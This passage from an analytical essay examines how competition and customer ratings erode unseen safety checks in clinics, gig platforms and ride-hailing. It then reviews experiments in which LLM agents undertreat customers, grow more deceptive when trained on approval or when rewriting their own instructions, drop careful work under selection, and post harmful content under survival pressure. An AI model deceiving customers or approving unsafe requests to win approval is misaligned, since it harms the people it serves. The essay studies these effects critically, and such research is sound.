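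American evidence supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. One Health Trust (2015) found more antibiotic prescribing in areas with more physician offices per person. Walk-in clinics strengthened the relationship in wealthier areas and weakened it in poorer ones. More offices also make it easier to see a doctor, so some of the extra prescriptions may have gone to people who would not otherwise have seen one.

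The main challenge comes from *Antibiotic Regulation and Physician Ownership* (2023), a working paper that also used Taiwanese data. It examined more than 10 million visits for viral respiratory infections, 12% of which ended with an antibiotic. Patients who received one were less likely to return to the same doctor. Doctors who owned their practice or dispensed drugs prescribed more antibiotics, and the number of doses rose with the profit margin.

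The two studies disagree about whether antibiotics helped clinics keep patients or only earned them money from drug sales. Bennett, Hung and Lauderdale note that prescription drugs brought in less than 20% of outpatient revenue, but most clinics had their own pharmacy and kept the profit. If that profit was the main motive, separating prescribing from selling would do more good than making it harder for patients to switch doctors. That separation would not have solved the problem at Cerebral, which earned its money from subscriptions.

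## Ratings and time targets on gig platforms

Cerebral's managers phoned clinicians who prescribed too little. Gig platforms, such as Uber and the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan, can put similar pressure on workers through software that records how each job went and assigns the next one.

A platform that could lose customers to a rival wants its workers to be quick and agreeable. It asks customers to rate them, and it may show the best-rated workers first or remove those whose average falls below a minimum. It can also set a deadline for each job and track each worker's acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs that the worker takes. These measures can pressure workers to be careless even if the platform never tells them to be, as when it instructs riders to stop at red lights but fines them for arriving late.

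Ratings can make a refusal more damaging than the leniency condition implies. A garage that failed a car risked losing that driver's business. A platform worker who refuses a customer may get a one-star rating, which can put off other customers or lower his position in the ranking they see. He can therefore lose work by refusing even if that customer would never have come back.

### Ratings from patients who left without antibiotics

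In 2018, Kathryn Martinez of the Cleveland Clinic and colleagues published a study of 8,437 visits for respiratory infections on a telemedicine service that patients could use without going through their own doctor. Healthcare Dive reports that about 66% of the visits ended with an antibiotic, although many such infections do not need one. Patients gave the top rating after 91% of visits that ended with an antibiotic, 86% of those with another drug and 72% of those with no prescription.

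A physician could therefore expect about 9 imperfect ratings from 100 such patients if all of them got antibiotics, 14 if they all got a different prescription, such as a cough medicine, and 28 if none got a prescription. These figures compare different patients, so part of the gap may reflect how ill they were or how well the physician listened.

Prescribing the cough medicine may have taken the physician longer. I.M. Matters' *Shorter telemedicine visits for respiratory tract infections associated with antibiotic prescribing* (2018) describes a related study in which visits took longer when the physician prescribed a drug other than an antibiotic than when the patient got an antibiotic or nothing. A physician in a hurry would thus have had two quick options, prescribing an antibiotic or prescribing nothing, and patients much preferred the antibiotic.

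Martinez said that ratings create "an incentive for physicians to do things that are not medically necessary," according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients?* The study shows that patients give physicians higher ratings for prescribing antibiotics, but it cannot show how many physicians prescribed them for that reason.

A later study gives reason to doubt that they must. *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) examined 47,695 rated video visits for colds and bronchitis at the American company Included Health. The company had trained its clinicians in when to prescribe antibiotics and how to explain a refusal, partly through role play.

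| | Martinez and colleagues | Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with an antibiotic | 66% | 14.8% |
| Top rating after an antibiotic | 91% | 97.7% |
| Top rating after another drug | 86% | 95.6% |
| Top rating after no prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

Included Health's clinicians prescribed far fewer antibiotics and still got excellent ratings. Visits that ended with another drug averaged 9.4 minutes, compared with 9.3 for those that ended with an antibiotic. Kambam and colleagues question whether the remaining differences in ratings mean much.

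Patient ratings could push clinicians to prescribe antibiotics, depending on how a platform uses them. In both studies, imperfect ratings were about three times as common after no prescription as after an antibiotic. At Included Health, patients who got no prescription gave one star in 2.4% of visits, compared with 0.1% for those who got an antibiotic. The average ratings work out at 4.83 and 4.97 stars, respectively. If a platform removed clinicians who averaged below 4.5, they could refuse antibiotics with little risk of removal. If it ranked clinicians against each other, a gap of 0.14 stars could move one a long way down the list, because nearly everyone averages close to five stars.

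The training may also explain less of the difference than the table suggests. The two services treated different patients in different years, and Kambam and colleagues counted only visits with a diagnosis of a cold or bronchitis. A clinician who wanted to prescribe an antibiotic could have recorded sinusitis, which sometimes calls for one, and the visit would not have been counted. Kambam and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for this. Even so, relabeling seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 66% and 14.8%.

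### How ratings lose their meaning

Customers have a harder time using ratings to find a careful worker when almost everyone has five stars. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online market for remote work such as programming and data entry. They found that the share of jobs that earned a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Filippas, Horton and Golden tested whether ratings had risen because workers improved by looking at other signs of employer satisfaction. The platform had begun asking employers for a second rating that workers would not see, and these private ratings fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose. Employers' written comments became somewhat warmer, but star ratings rose much faster. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues estimate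 that more than half of the increase in ratings was inflation, meaning higher scores from employers who were no more satisfied.

Employers seem to inflate ratings mainly out of kindness. They know that a bad rating can keep a worker from getting jobs, so many avoid giving one. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28% gave four or more stars in public. As low ratings become rare, each one does more damage, which makes employers even less willing to give them.

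A change in the platform's rules supports this explanation. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, in batches that hid who had given which score. Workers still could not retaliate against a particular employer, but their prospects now depended on these ratings too. The scores began to rise immediately, while the written comments changed little. Hiding the rater's identity was therefore not enough to keep employers rating honestly. In the version published in 2022, Filippas and colleagues report rising ratings in all five marketplaces they examined.

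Rating inflation gives a worker more to fear from one angry customer. If he has 20 five-star ratings and then gets one star, his average drops to 4.81, below the 4.85 that employers in this market were giving on average by May 2016. Many customers will be too kind to leave such a rating, but a customer he has just refused has less reason to be kind. The same may be true of people who rate a chatbot after it turns them down.

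Honest ratings would not show whether a service had done the checks that customers can't see, either. The woman renewing her blood thinner would probably give five stars to a quick, polite service that had skipped the drug interaction check.

### Delivery deadlines

A customer can easily tell that a meal is late, but not that the rider ran a red light on the way. Suppose a rider in a Chinese city has 30 minutes to deliver a meal that takes the restaurant 15 minutes to cook. The ride takes 17 minutes if he obeys every signal and 14 if he does not. Being late costs him 5 yuan. If the police catch one such trip in 200 and fine him 50 yuan, running the lights costs him 0.25 yuan per trip in expected fines.

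The rider must also weigh his own chance of being hurt, which may well be enough to stop him. But the danger to pedestrians does not affect his pay. And a rider who takes these risks 30 times a day without a crash may come to underestimate them.

A rider could refuse orders from slow restaurants instead of rushing. But according to *The association between workloads and health hazard among delivery riders in China*, platforms consider a rider's past rejection rate when they allocate orders, along with his location, his workload, the weather and the traffic, so refusing an order could mean fewer or worse orders later. Riders told Seow and Zhang (2021) that they were blamed for delays and that the system made it hard to reject orders from slow merchants.

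Meituan replied that it calculated the time for each journey in four ways, used the longest and added a buffer. It said that rider safety came first and that riders could contest unfair fines. These are sensible protections, but how well they work depends on the data behind the calculations. If all four methods are based on past deliveries, riders who speed will shorten the time that all riders are given for later deliveries.

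Research on Chinese riders mostly supports the link between deadlines and danger. Xu, Ru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 47 sources in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* and concluded that late penalties, bad reviews and heavy workloads may increase crashes by making riders hurry or lose concentration. In a survey in Hangzhou, riders knowingly took high risks, mainly because of income pressure and strict time limits. In Guangzhou, 70% of the riders surveyed worked at least 55 hours a week, so fatigue is another likely cause.

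Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, analyzed 10,103 of riders' social media comments and interviewed 32 riders. Riders raised time pressure most widely but largely accepted it as routine. They were angriest about penalties and the lack of insurance and other protection. This suggests complaints are a poor guide to danger, since riders may have stopped complaining about the deadlines that make them hurry.

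Most of the studies in the review, though, surveyed riders only once and relied on self-reports, which makes it hard to tell whether deadlines cause crashes. A rider who has crashed may blame the deadline, and a rider who needs money badly may both take more orders and ride faster. To isolate the effect of deadlines, a platform would have to give randomly chosen riders more time and compare their crash rate with that of other riders.

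### China's price war of 2025

China's food-delivery market had two main companies until February 2025, when the online retailer JD.com launched its own service. Meituan had about 75% of the market and Alibaba's Ele.me had about 25%, according to Fortune's *JD.com's delivery clash with Meituan may worsen $70 billion rout* (2025). JD.com announced more than $1.4 billion in discounts and dropped commissions for some restaurants. Zhang (2025) reported that by July, JD.com and Alibaba had together pledged 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) in discounts, and daily orders had risen from 100 million at the start of the year to 250 million.

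Discounts made some meals almost free. The business newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), in *叫停“倒贴抢市场” 外卖新规剑指平台内卷* (2026), describes a 42.9-yuan food order for which the customer paid 0.01 yuan, the restaurant covered 27.9 yuan and the platform covered 14.99. Sixth Tone's *Food Delivery Sales Frenzy Brings Bargains — and Market Turmoil* (2025) reports that promotions on one weekend in July overwhelmed drink shops, crashed apps and sent riders scrambling.

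Some observers say that riders also became less careful. Lin Xianping, an academic quoted by 北京商报, said that platforms had cut delivery times and pushed riders to speed, which sharply increased the risk of accidents. Chinese authorities had promised before the summer to act against shorter delivery times, which they linked to more traffic violations and accidents, according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong workers strike against the algorithmic exploitation of Keeta* (2025).

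But the public case that the price war endangered riders rests on statements like these and lacks crash figures. A count of crashes would not settle the question, because if orders rose two and a half times, crashes would too, even if each delivery were as dangerous as before. A better measure is crashes per delivery, before and during the price war. The number of deliveries is also uncertain, because Lin said the subsidies had produced a flood of fake orders.

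The price war might not have hurt riders. Investors and restaurants paid for the discounts, so the platforms did not have to fund them by cutting delivery costs. New platforms also need riders, and rivals that compete for workers may have to treat them better. JD.com, for example, planned to hire 100,000 riders full time. Riders had already complained about deadlines in 2021, when Meituan had far less competition, so the pressure did not begin with the price war.

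Regulators treated the price war mainly as unfair competition. They called in the platforms in May and July 2025. In January 2026, China's antitrust authorities opened an investigation into price wars and the manipulation of online traffic (Caixin, *Beijing Tightens Scrutiny of Food Delivery Giants Amid Price Wars*, 2026). In June they published ten draft rules. The draft would ban sales below cost and stop platforms from forcing restaurants to join promotions (Yin, *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms*, 2026). It would also require platforms to disclose data on their subsidies (Xu, *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*, 2026). All three companies said they supported the draft, and Meituan said it would help the industry compete on quality and service.

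The regulator said the price war had harmed riders, among others, but these provisions would not give riders more time to make deliveries. They could even tighten deadlines, because platforms that can no longer offer cheaper meals may try harder to deliver faster. Similarly, New York's garages could not compete on the price of an emissions test, so they competed on leniency.

### Checks on drivers and food sellers

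Platforms also decide who may work or sell through them. This screening is hidden from customers, so a passenger cannot tell how thoroughly Uber checked her driver's background.

In December 2015 the city of Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint-based criminal checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and its rival Lyft already ran background checks based on names and public records, and they spent more than $8 million on a ballot measure to replace the rules. Voters rejected the measure in May 2016. Both companies left Austin within days and came back a year later, when a state law without a fingerprint requirement overrode the city's rules.

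The companies argued that their own checks were good enough, and that fingerprint databases often record an arrest but not its outcome, which can exclude people who were never convicted and puts minorities at a disadvantage. This is a real drawback of a stricter check. But smaller ride-hailing services accepted the rule and operated in Austin while the two companies were away, so the rule did not make the business impossible.

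Fear of losing drivers is a more likely motive for Uber and Lyft's opposition to the fingerprint check than competition between them. The rule applied to both companies, so neither could have gained on the other by skipping the check. But many people drive only a few hours a week and may not bother to sign up if they first have to give fingerprints. Fewer drivers would mean longer waits, which passengers notice at once.

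In August 2025 the *New York Times*, citing sealed court records, reported that Uber had received a report of sexual assault or sexual misconduct in the United States about every eight minutes between 2017 and 2022. The newspaper also reported that Uber had studied measures such as video recording and matching women with female drivers, but had delayed some or declined to make them mandatory. Uber replied that about three-quarters of the reports concerned less serious conduct, such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance, and that the vast majority of trips ended without incident.

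Competition may have encouraged one of these measures. Lyft began to offer women a preference for female drivers in 2023, and Uber announced a similar option in the United States in 2025. Passengers can see who is driving, so this feature can attract customers in a way that a better database search cannot. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because lawsuits and press coverage were also pushing Uber to act.

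Chinese delivery platforms also neglected a check that customers cannot see, and on a much larger scale. In April 2026 the market regulator fined seven platforms a total of 3.59 billion yuan ($530 million) for failing to vet food sellers properly (Cheng, *Seven food platforms penalized 3.6b yuan*, 2026). Investigators found about 67,000 fictitious shops (Digital Policy Alert, *State Administration for Market Regulation issued administrative penalty decisions*, 2026). A customer who orders from such a shop sees a normal listing and does not know who cooked the food. Being large and well known did not prevent the neglect, though the case does not show that the price war caused it.

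### Cheating that platforms do catch

Platforms can also make workers more honest. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, compared taxis with Uber cars in New York that made the same trip at the same time. On airport trips with a metered fare, where a longer route earns the driver more, taxi drivers drove 8% farther than Uber drivers on average. They took passengers from out of town on even longer routes. The detours also made trips slower, so drivers were not taking them to save time.

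Taxi drivers did not take longer routes than Uber drivers when a detour would not earn them more, as on airport trips with a flat fare or short trips within Manhattan, where a driver can soon find another passenger. Better navigation at Uber would not explain this pattern. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi also examined whether Uber simply attracts more honest people, partly by following drivers who switched from taxis to Uber, and the results did not fit that explanation.

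The likely explanation is that Uber records every route and makes it easy to complain. A visitor who does not know the city would struggle to notice a taxi driver's detour, but she can follow an Uber trip on her phone, and the company can check the route afterwards. In the terms of the leniency condition, tracking raises the chance of detection but does not remove the temptation. When surge pricing raised Uber drivers' fares at busy times, they too took longer routes to the airport.

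This is good evidence that monitoring works when the platform wants it to. A passenger who pays for a detour may switch to Lyft, so Uber loses money if it ignores the problem. The same location data could show that a delivery rider speeds or rides against traffic. But the customer gets dinner sooner and has no reason to complain, and the pedestrians the rider endangers don't rate him. A platform that punished riders for this would have slower deliveries than its rivals.

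Refusals are harder still for a platform to judge, because an angry customer looks much the same in the data whether the worker was rude or correctly refused a request. Someone has to review the case itself, as Included Health in effect did by training its clinicians to a medical standard instead of letting ratings guide them. Its antibiotic rate stayed low and its patients stayed satisfied, so a platform can support its workers' refusals without driving most customers away.

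## What language-model agents do when they compete for customers

Included Health trained its clinicians to refuse unnecessary antibiotics. A company that uses software to decide on customers' requests can likewise train it either to refuse or to please. An *LLM agent* is a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, set up to make decisions or take actions on someone's behalf. Several research teams have put such agents into small artificial markets to see how they treat customers.

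### A market run entirely by GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play every role in the credence-goods market described earlier. The market again had four sellers and four customers, with the same costs and values.

Each seller had one of three goals or, in the default group, none. Self-interested sellers had to maximize their own earnings, fairness-minded sellers had to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, and welfare-minded sellers had to maximize the two sides' total earnings. Every seller decided how it would treat all four customers before learning which of them had chosen it, so the results include undertreatment planned by sellers that no customer chose.

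Erlei and Meub first ran 600 single-round markets. Without any safeguard, no customer bought under three of the four seller goals. Default and fairness-minded sellers set an average price of 8 for the expensive treatment, and self-interested sellers set 7. Customers were right to stay out of most of these markets, because the default and self-interested sellers always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The fairness-minded sellers almost never planned to undertreat anyone, but customers couldn't know that. The welfare-minded sellers, who set prices of 2 for the cheap treatment and 6 for the expensive one, attracted nearly every customer.

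When a liability rule required sellers to solve the customer's problem, every customer bought, regardless of the sellers' goal. Most sellers still charged 8 for the expensive treatment, although theory predicts that competition will lower the price to 5.

When customers could verify which treatment they had received, self-interested sellers asked 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one. They would have earned 3 on either, so they had no reason to cheat, but customers stayed away. Default sellers asked 4 and 7, which would have earned them 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one. Customers should have expected the cheap treatment at those prices, but all of them bought. They seem to have looked at how high the prices were and ignored the sellers' incentives.

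In a second set of markets, the same agents met for 16 rounds. Few customers bought from self-interested sellers at first, but most did from the fourth round on, once prices had fallen. The table shows the averages for 16-round markets without safeguards, in which customers could not recognize sellers from one round to the next.

| Sellers' goal | Customers who bought | Average price paid | Undertreatment of serious problems | Seller's profit per round |
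|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default) | 77% | 4.7 | 99.8% | 2.04 |
| Own earnings | 67% | 3.9 | 100% | 1.31 |
| Fairness | 100% | 4.4 | 2% | −0.01 |
| Total earnings | 100% | 3.4 | 6% | −0.82 |

The students who played the same game undertreated 73% of serious problems and charged about 5.4. The default AI sellers charged less than the students and were considerably less honest.

Among the honest AI sellers, the fairness-minded ones roughly broke even and the welfare-minded ones lost 0.82 a round. They could keep operating only because the experiment never forced sellers out for losing money. In a real market they would have had to raise their prices or leave, and the sellers who undertreat would have remained.

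Customers did little to punish dishonesty. As calculated earlier, a customer who expects the cheap treatment should pay at most 3, but customers kept paying more than that to sellers who nearly always undertreated them. In a version where customers could recognize individual sellers, the four customers of self-interested sellers earned a total of 55 over 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out.

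The customers also tended to choose the same seller. A seller that attracted any customers attracted about three of the four, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment. This is presumably because the customers all ran on the same model and looked for the lowest price. If patients let similar assistants choose where they renew prescriptions, a company that charged a dollar more to pay for extra checks could lose most of its customers at once.

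Erlei and Meub found that neither reputation nor verifiability reliably made sellers more honest. When customers could recognize individual sellers, undertreatment fell from almost 100% to 87% among default sellers but stayed at 100% among self-interested ones. With verifiability, undertreatment was at least 97% in both groups. Recognition raised total earnings in markets with default sellers and lowered them in markets with self-interested sellers.

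That last comparison is hard to trust. If half of all problems are serious and sellers always undertreat, the eight players can earn at most 12 a round on average. But the reported average for self-interested sellers whom customers could not recognize is about 15, which is possible only if well under half of the problems in those markets were serious. An uneven draw of problems could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of reputation.

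A larger limitation is that every market had four sellers. The default sellers planned to undertreat in the first round, before any rival had cut a price, so they did not learn this from competition. Competition did push prices so low that careful work was no longer profitable. The experiment also used only one model, and stronger models released since then may read a price list better.

### Sellers that disclosed their goal

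Customers would have done better if they had known which sellers cared about fairness. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested what happens when customers can find this out, in an earlier experiment with human participants. Participants playing sellers could delegate their decisions to an AI model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in some versions could also choose its goal. Most delegated, and more did so when they could set the goal. The two goals they chose most often were to maximize total earnings and to maximize their own.

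A goal of maximizing the combined earnings of customer and seller rules out undertreatment. Solving a serious problem is worth 10 to the customer and costs the seller 6, a gain of 4, while the cheap treatment would cost 2 and leave the problem unsolved. A customer who knows that the seller's software has this goal can safely pay 5, even though the software may still charge the higher price for cheap work.

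When customers could see the goals of the sellers' software, sellers using welfare-minded software took business from sellers using self-interested software and from those who made their own decisions. These markets were more efficient than markets with only human players, even without liability or verifiability. When Erlei hid the software's goals, the gains disappeared. Competition therefore rewarded honesty when customers could tell which sellers were honest.

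The experiment guaranteed that the disclosed goal was the real one, but a prescribing company could say its goal was patient welfare and still tune its software to keep subscribers. Somebody would therefore have to inspect the software or test its decisions. Disclosure could also backfire, because the man who wants stimulants would look for the company whose stated goal was customer satisfaction.

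### Training on customers' approval

The agents in these markets had fixed goals, but a company can keep changing its software in response to customers, for example by training a model on the answers they prefer.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different backgrounds, who each said what they thought of both versions and voted for one.

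El and Zou tried two training methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* discards the losing version and trains the model to write more like the winning one. *Text feedback* does this and also trains the model to predict the voters' comments, so it can learn which parts of a pitch they liked. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new texts for harmful content, such as claims that contradicted the product description.

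The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of votes against the untrained model, minus 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | False or misleading texts before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
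| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract of El and Zou's paper reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 6.3-point gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its rate of misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.41%. The 14% rise came from text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. When El and Zou ran the checker three times on the untrained Llama's pitches, the rate varied from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider range than either increase.

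Other increases are too big to dismiss. Qwen's rate of false social media posts nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49, and all three runs of the checker gave very similar results. Misleading sales pitches also became more common in all eight comparisons El and Zou made. Most of these increases were small, but such a consistent pattern would be surprising if training had no effect. In one case, the trained model praised a watch cover's soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone and the untrained model had not said what the cover was made of.

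Training sometimes reduced harm. Llama wrote false posts less often under both training methods, even as its posts won more votes. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income, harm fell in seven of 20 comparisons, compared with two of 20 with the original audience. The audience evidently affects what a model learns from approval.

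The voters never saw the product descriptions, so they could not mark a pitch down for a false detail. Patients likewise cannot see whether a prescribing agent has checked for drug interactions, so they can reward it for being quick and friendly but not for checking. Real people were no harder to persuade than simulated ones, and in a separate test people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 cases.

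The study provides less evidence about the effect of the number of rivals. Each vote compared two texts by the same model, and a monopolist could run the same training. Competition would matter by making companies more eager to use that training.

### How users rate a refusal

If customers mark down refusals, as they seem to, training on their approval would make a provider lenient. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stefan Pasch's 2025 study of the site found that refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary answers, though the gap was smaller when the request was clearly sensitive. Patients on the telemedicine services described earlier also gave lower ratings when they got no prescription.

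Chatbot Arena's users represent patients poorly. Many are testing the models and would not be harmed by a dangerous answer. They also see a refusal next to a second answer, which makes the refusal look worse, though a patient with two prescribing apps can make much the same comparison.

A company can turn these ratings into leniency without training anything. Suppose it tests two models on 10,000 customers each, and one request in ten is unsafe. The careful model refuses all the unsafe requests, so it refuses 10% of customers. The lenient one refuses only 4%. Suppose also that 95% of approved customers are satisfied, but only 60% of refused ones. The careful model then satisfies

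0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% = 91.5%

of its customers, and the lenient one satisfies

0.96 × 95% + 0.04 × 60% = 93.6%.

With 10,000 customers per model, this gap is far too large to be chance. The lenient model has made 600 wrong approvals, and most of the customers who received them are pleased. A manager who looks only at satisfaction will choose that model and may believe it gives better service.

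Such a choice is harder to notice than Cerebral's emails to clinicians, because nobody has to ask for more approvals. The company only has to keep choosing the version with the highest satisfaction score. A safeguard would be to test each version on requests whose right answer is known and reject any version that approves too many unsafe requests, whatever its satisfaction score.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

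A company might also let an agent revise its own instructions after seeing what won or lost a customer. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 50 bidding contests, each between two agents competing for the same contract. Every bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played the client and saw only the bidders' claims, while another copy compared those claims with the profiles. After a session, a bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions once.

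In one version of the contest, the instructions told bidders only to highlight their strengths and did not mention deception. After the rewriting, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models' shares rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

The bidders misstated their abilities from the start, so the rewriting did not introduce lying. Depending on the model, between 84% and 94% of the first sessions contained at least one false claim. The increase in wins is hard to interpret because the client had to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet the reported win rates in the starting contests were 12% or less for every model on both sides.

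Honesty did better than the paper's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*, suggests. Ying and colleagues also steered some bidders towards honesty and others towards deception as the bidders rewrote their own instructions. Gemini won every contest when steered towards honesty. In contests new to the bidders, Qwen won 67% of the time with honest steering and 100% with deceptive steering, compared with 11% to 22% for bidders that had not revised their instructions. These results show the value of lying less rather than of complete honesty, because the "honest" bidders still made false claims in about 40% of their turns.

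Most of this is about boasting. A provider of prescriptions may also boast, for instance by overstating how thoroughly it checks. Competition could also reduce refusals. An agent that reviewed the customers it had lost that day would find many it had refused, and it might rewrite its instructions to refuse fewer, even if no one told it to be lenient. A rule it could not edit might prevent this.

### Copying whatever survives

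Agents can become careless even if they never learn which behavior earns money. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents answered difficult arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents knew nothing about money or bankruptcy and got no feedback.

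One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 unit for every token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, roughly a word or less). In a third, neutral version, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round to measure the effect of rewording alone.

| Market | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
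|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the difference. Where agents paid for tokens, one that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt within five rounds, while one that wrote 160 lost 60 a round and lasted about 17 rounds. Agents survived by skipping the working, which usually leads to wrong answers. By the end, their instructions included lines such as "Silence is mandatory." Where wrong answers cost 500 units, an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even, and the surviving instructions told agents to work step by step.

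This resembles the invented case of Alder and Birch, two companies whose prescription renewals looked equally good to customers. Nobody in the token market asked for carelessness or penalized it. Buyers paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones, so the market removed the agents that spent the most on getting answers right. The fine worked much like a liability rule and reversed this result.

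A prescribing company could drift in this way if it regularly copied its cheapest configuration. Asking another question, searching a patient's records and comparing her medicines all take tokens, and escalating a case takes a physician's time as well. If nobody measures wrong approvals, the configuration that checks and escalates least will look the most efficient.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose a task in which accuracy depends heavily on writing out the steps, so the collapse they found is probably steeper than a typical one. The agents did not compete for customers. Each went bankrupt independently of the others, and they competed only in the sense that a successful agent's instructions filled the place of a bankrupt one. The experiment shows that selection can remove care that nobody pays for, but not that more rivals remove it faster.

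### A market in which harm did not pay

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), the less harmful agents earned more. Ten models chose memes (captioned images) about news events and posted them to online communities for *karma*, a score based on users' votes. The options for each event included harmful memes, such as ones that mocked people's ethnicity or disability or spread false claims about public figures.

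In a tournament among all ten models, the top three were those that picked harmful memes least often. The winner, Qwen3-235B, picked them 22% of the time and earned 74,309 karma, while Gemma3-27B picked them 92% of the time and came last with 32,465. Sakib and colleagues estimated that nine of the ten models would have earned more karma by replacing every harmful pick with a funny, harmless one.

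The reason lies in the scoring rule. Let b be a meme's basic popularity. A harmless meme in a suitable community earned 6b. A harmful one also earned 6b if it stayed up, but moderators removed it 30% of the time, and then the agent lost 4b. On average, a harmful meme therefore earned

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

or half as much. Harmful memes had a slightly higher basic popularity, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. The best harmful choice was worth less than the best harmless one in all 98 events that the researchers used.

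In terms of the leniency condition, d × F exceeded the gain, which is unusual. Moderators in this market caught almost a third of all violations immediately, whereas the regulator in the invented garage example caught one in a thousand. According to Sakib and colleagues, harmful memes would have become competitive in a typical event if the removal rate had been below about 9%. The tournament is thus good evidence that careful agents can win when detection is likely, but weak evidence about prescribing, where detection is usually slow and rare.

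The agents also responded poorly to their incentives. They often chose harmful posts even when told that moderators might remove them. When Sakib and colleagues raised the disclosed removal rate from 30% to 50%, the agents chose such posts no less often. A fine that would deter a profit-minded garage owner may therefore fail to deter an AI agent directly. It could still work if the company running the agent notices the losses and changes the software.

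Sakib and colleagues suggest that having a post removed did not deter the agents in the tournament either, because agents picked harmful memes 63% of the time after a removal and 35% after a round without one. This comparison is less convincing because agents that often pick harmful memes also have more posts removed, so the rounds after a removal come mostly from those agents.

In separate single-agent tests, all ten models picked harmful memes more often when they faced removal from the game for missing a karma target. The average increase was 15 percentage points. In a follow-up test with three of the models, asking them to earn as much karma as possible had no clear effect, but adding the threat of elimination, even in calm language, raised harmful picks from 30% to 39%. This effect may matter for new companies, which, like the new garages in New York, often face closure if they do not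 grow.

Averaged over the ten models in the paper's figures, harmful picks made up 43% of choices when agents played alone without the survival threat and 46% in the tournament, where each agent had nine rivals. Six models picked harmful memes more often in the tournament and four less often. The tournament also had other special rules, such as a penalty when several agents chose the same community, so the comparison is rough and this small difference could easily have nothing to do with competition.

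### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured how often AI providers refuse or escalate requests for a regulated service as the number of rivals changes. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) calls for artificial societies of agents whose rules researchers can adjust and measure. A simulated market for prescription renewals would be fairly cheap to build.

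The researchers would write several thousand renewal requests and ask physicians to decide in advance which ones a provider should approve, refuse or escalate. Each provider would be an AI agent that could ask questions, look up records and pay about $4 to escalate a case. The researchers would randomly assign markets to have one, two, four or eight providers. The number of customers per provider should stay the same, because otherwise providers with more competitors would also earn less, and lower income alone might make them careless.

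Some markets would contain customers who want approval and try another provider after a refusal, while others would contain customers who want care but can see only price and waiting time. If wrong approvals rose with the number of rivals only in the first kind of market, the natural remedy would be to make it harder to shop for approval. If they rose only in the second, it would make more sense to inspect the checks that customers can't see or make providers pay for harm.

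The experiment should also separate an agent's own decisions from the changes its company makes to it. In half of the markets, the agents' instructions would stay fixed. In the other half, a simulated manager would see each agent's profits and ratings after every period and could rewrite its instructions or replace the model. Fixed agents might not respond much to the number of rivals, since Erlei and Meub's sellers planned to undertreat before they had faced any competition, but the managers might respond a great deal.

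A market with one provider and a manager who sees customer ratings would be an important control. If that provider became as lenient as those with seven rivals, the cause would be the ratings rather than the competition. In another control, managers would copy instructions at random, as in the neutral version of the arithmetic market, to show how far the agents drift without selection for profit.

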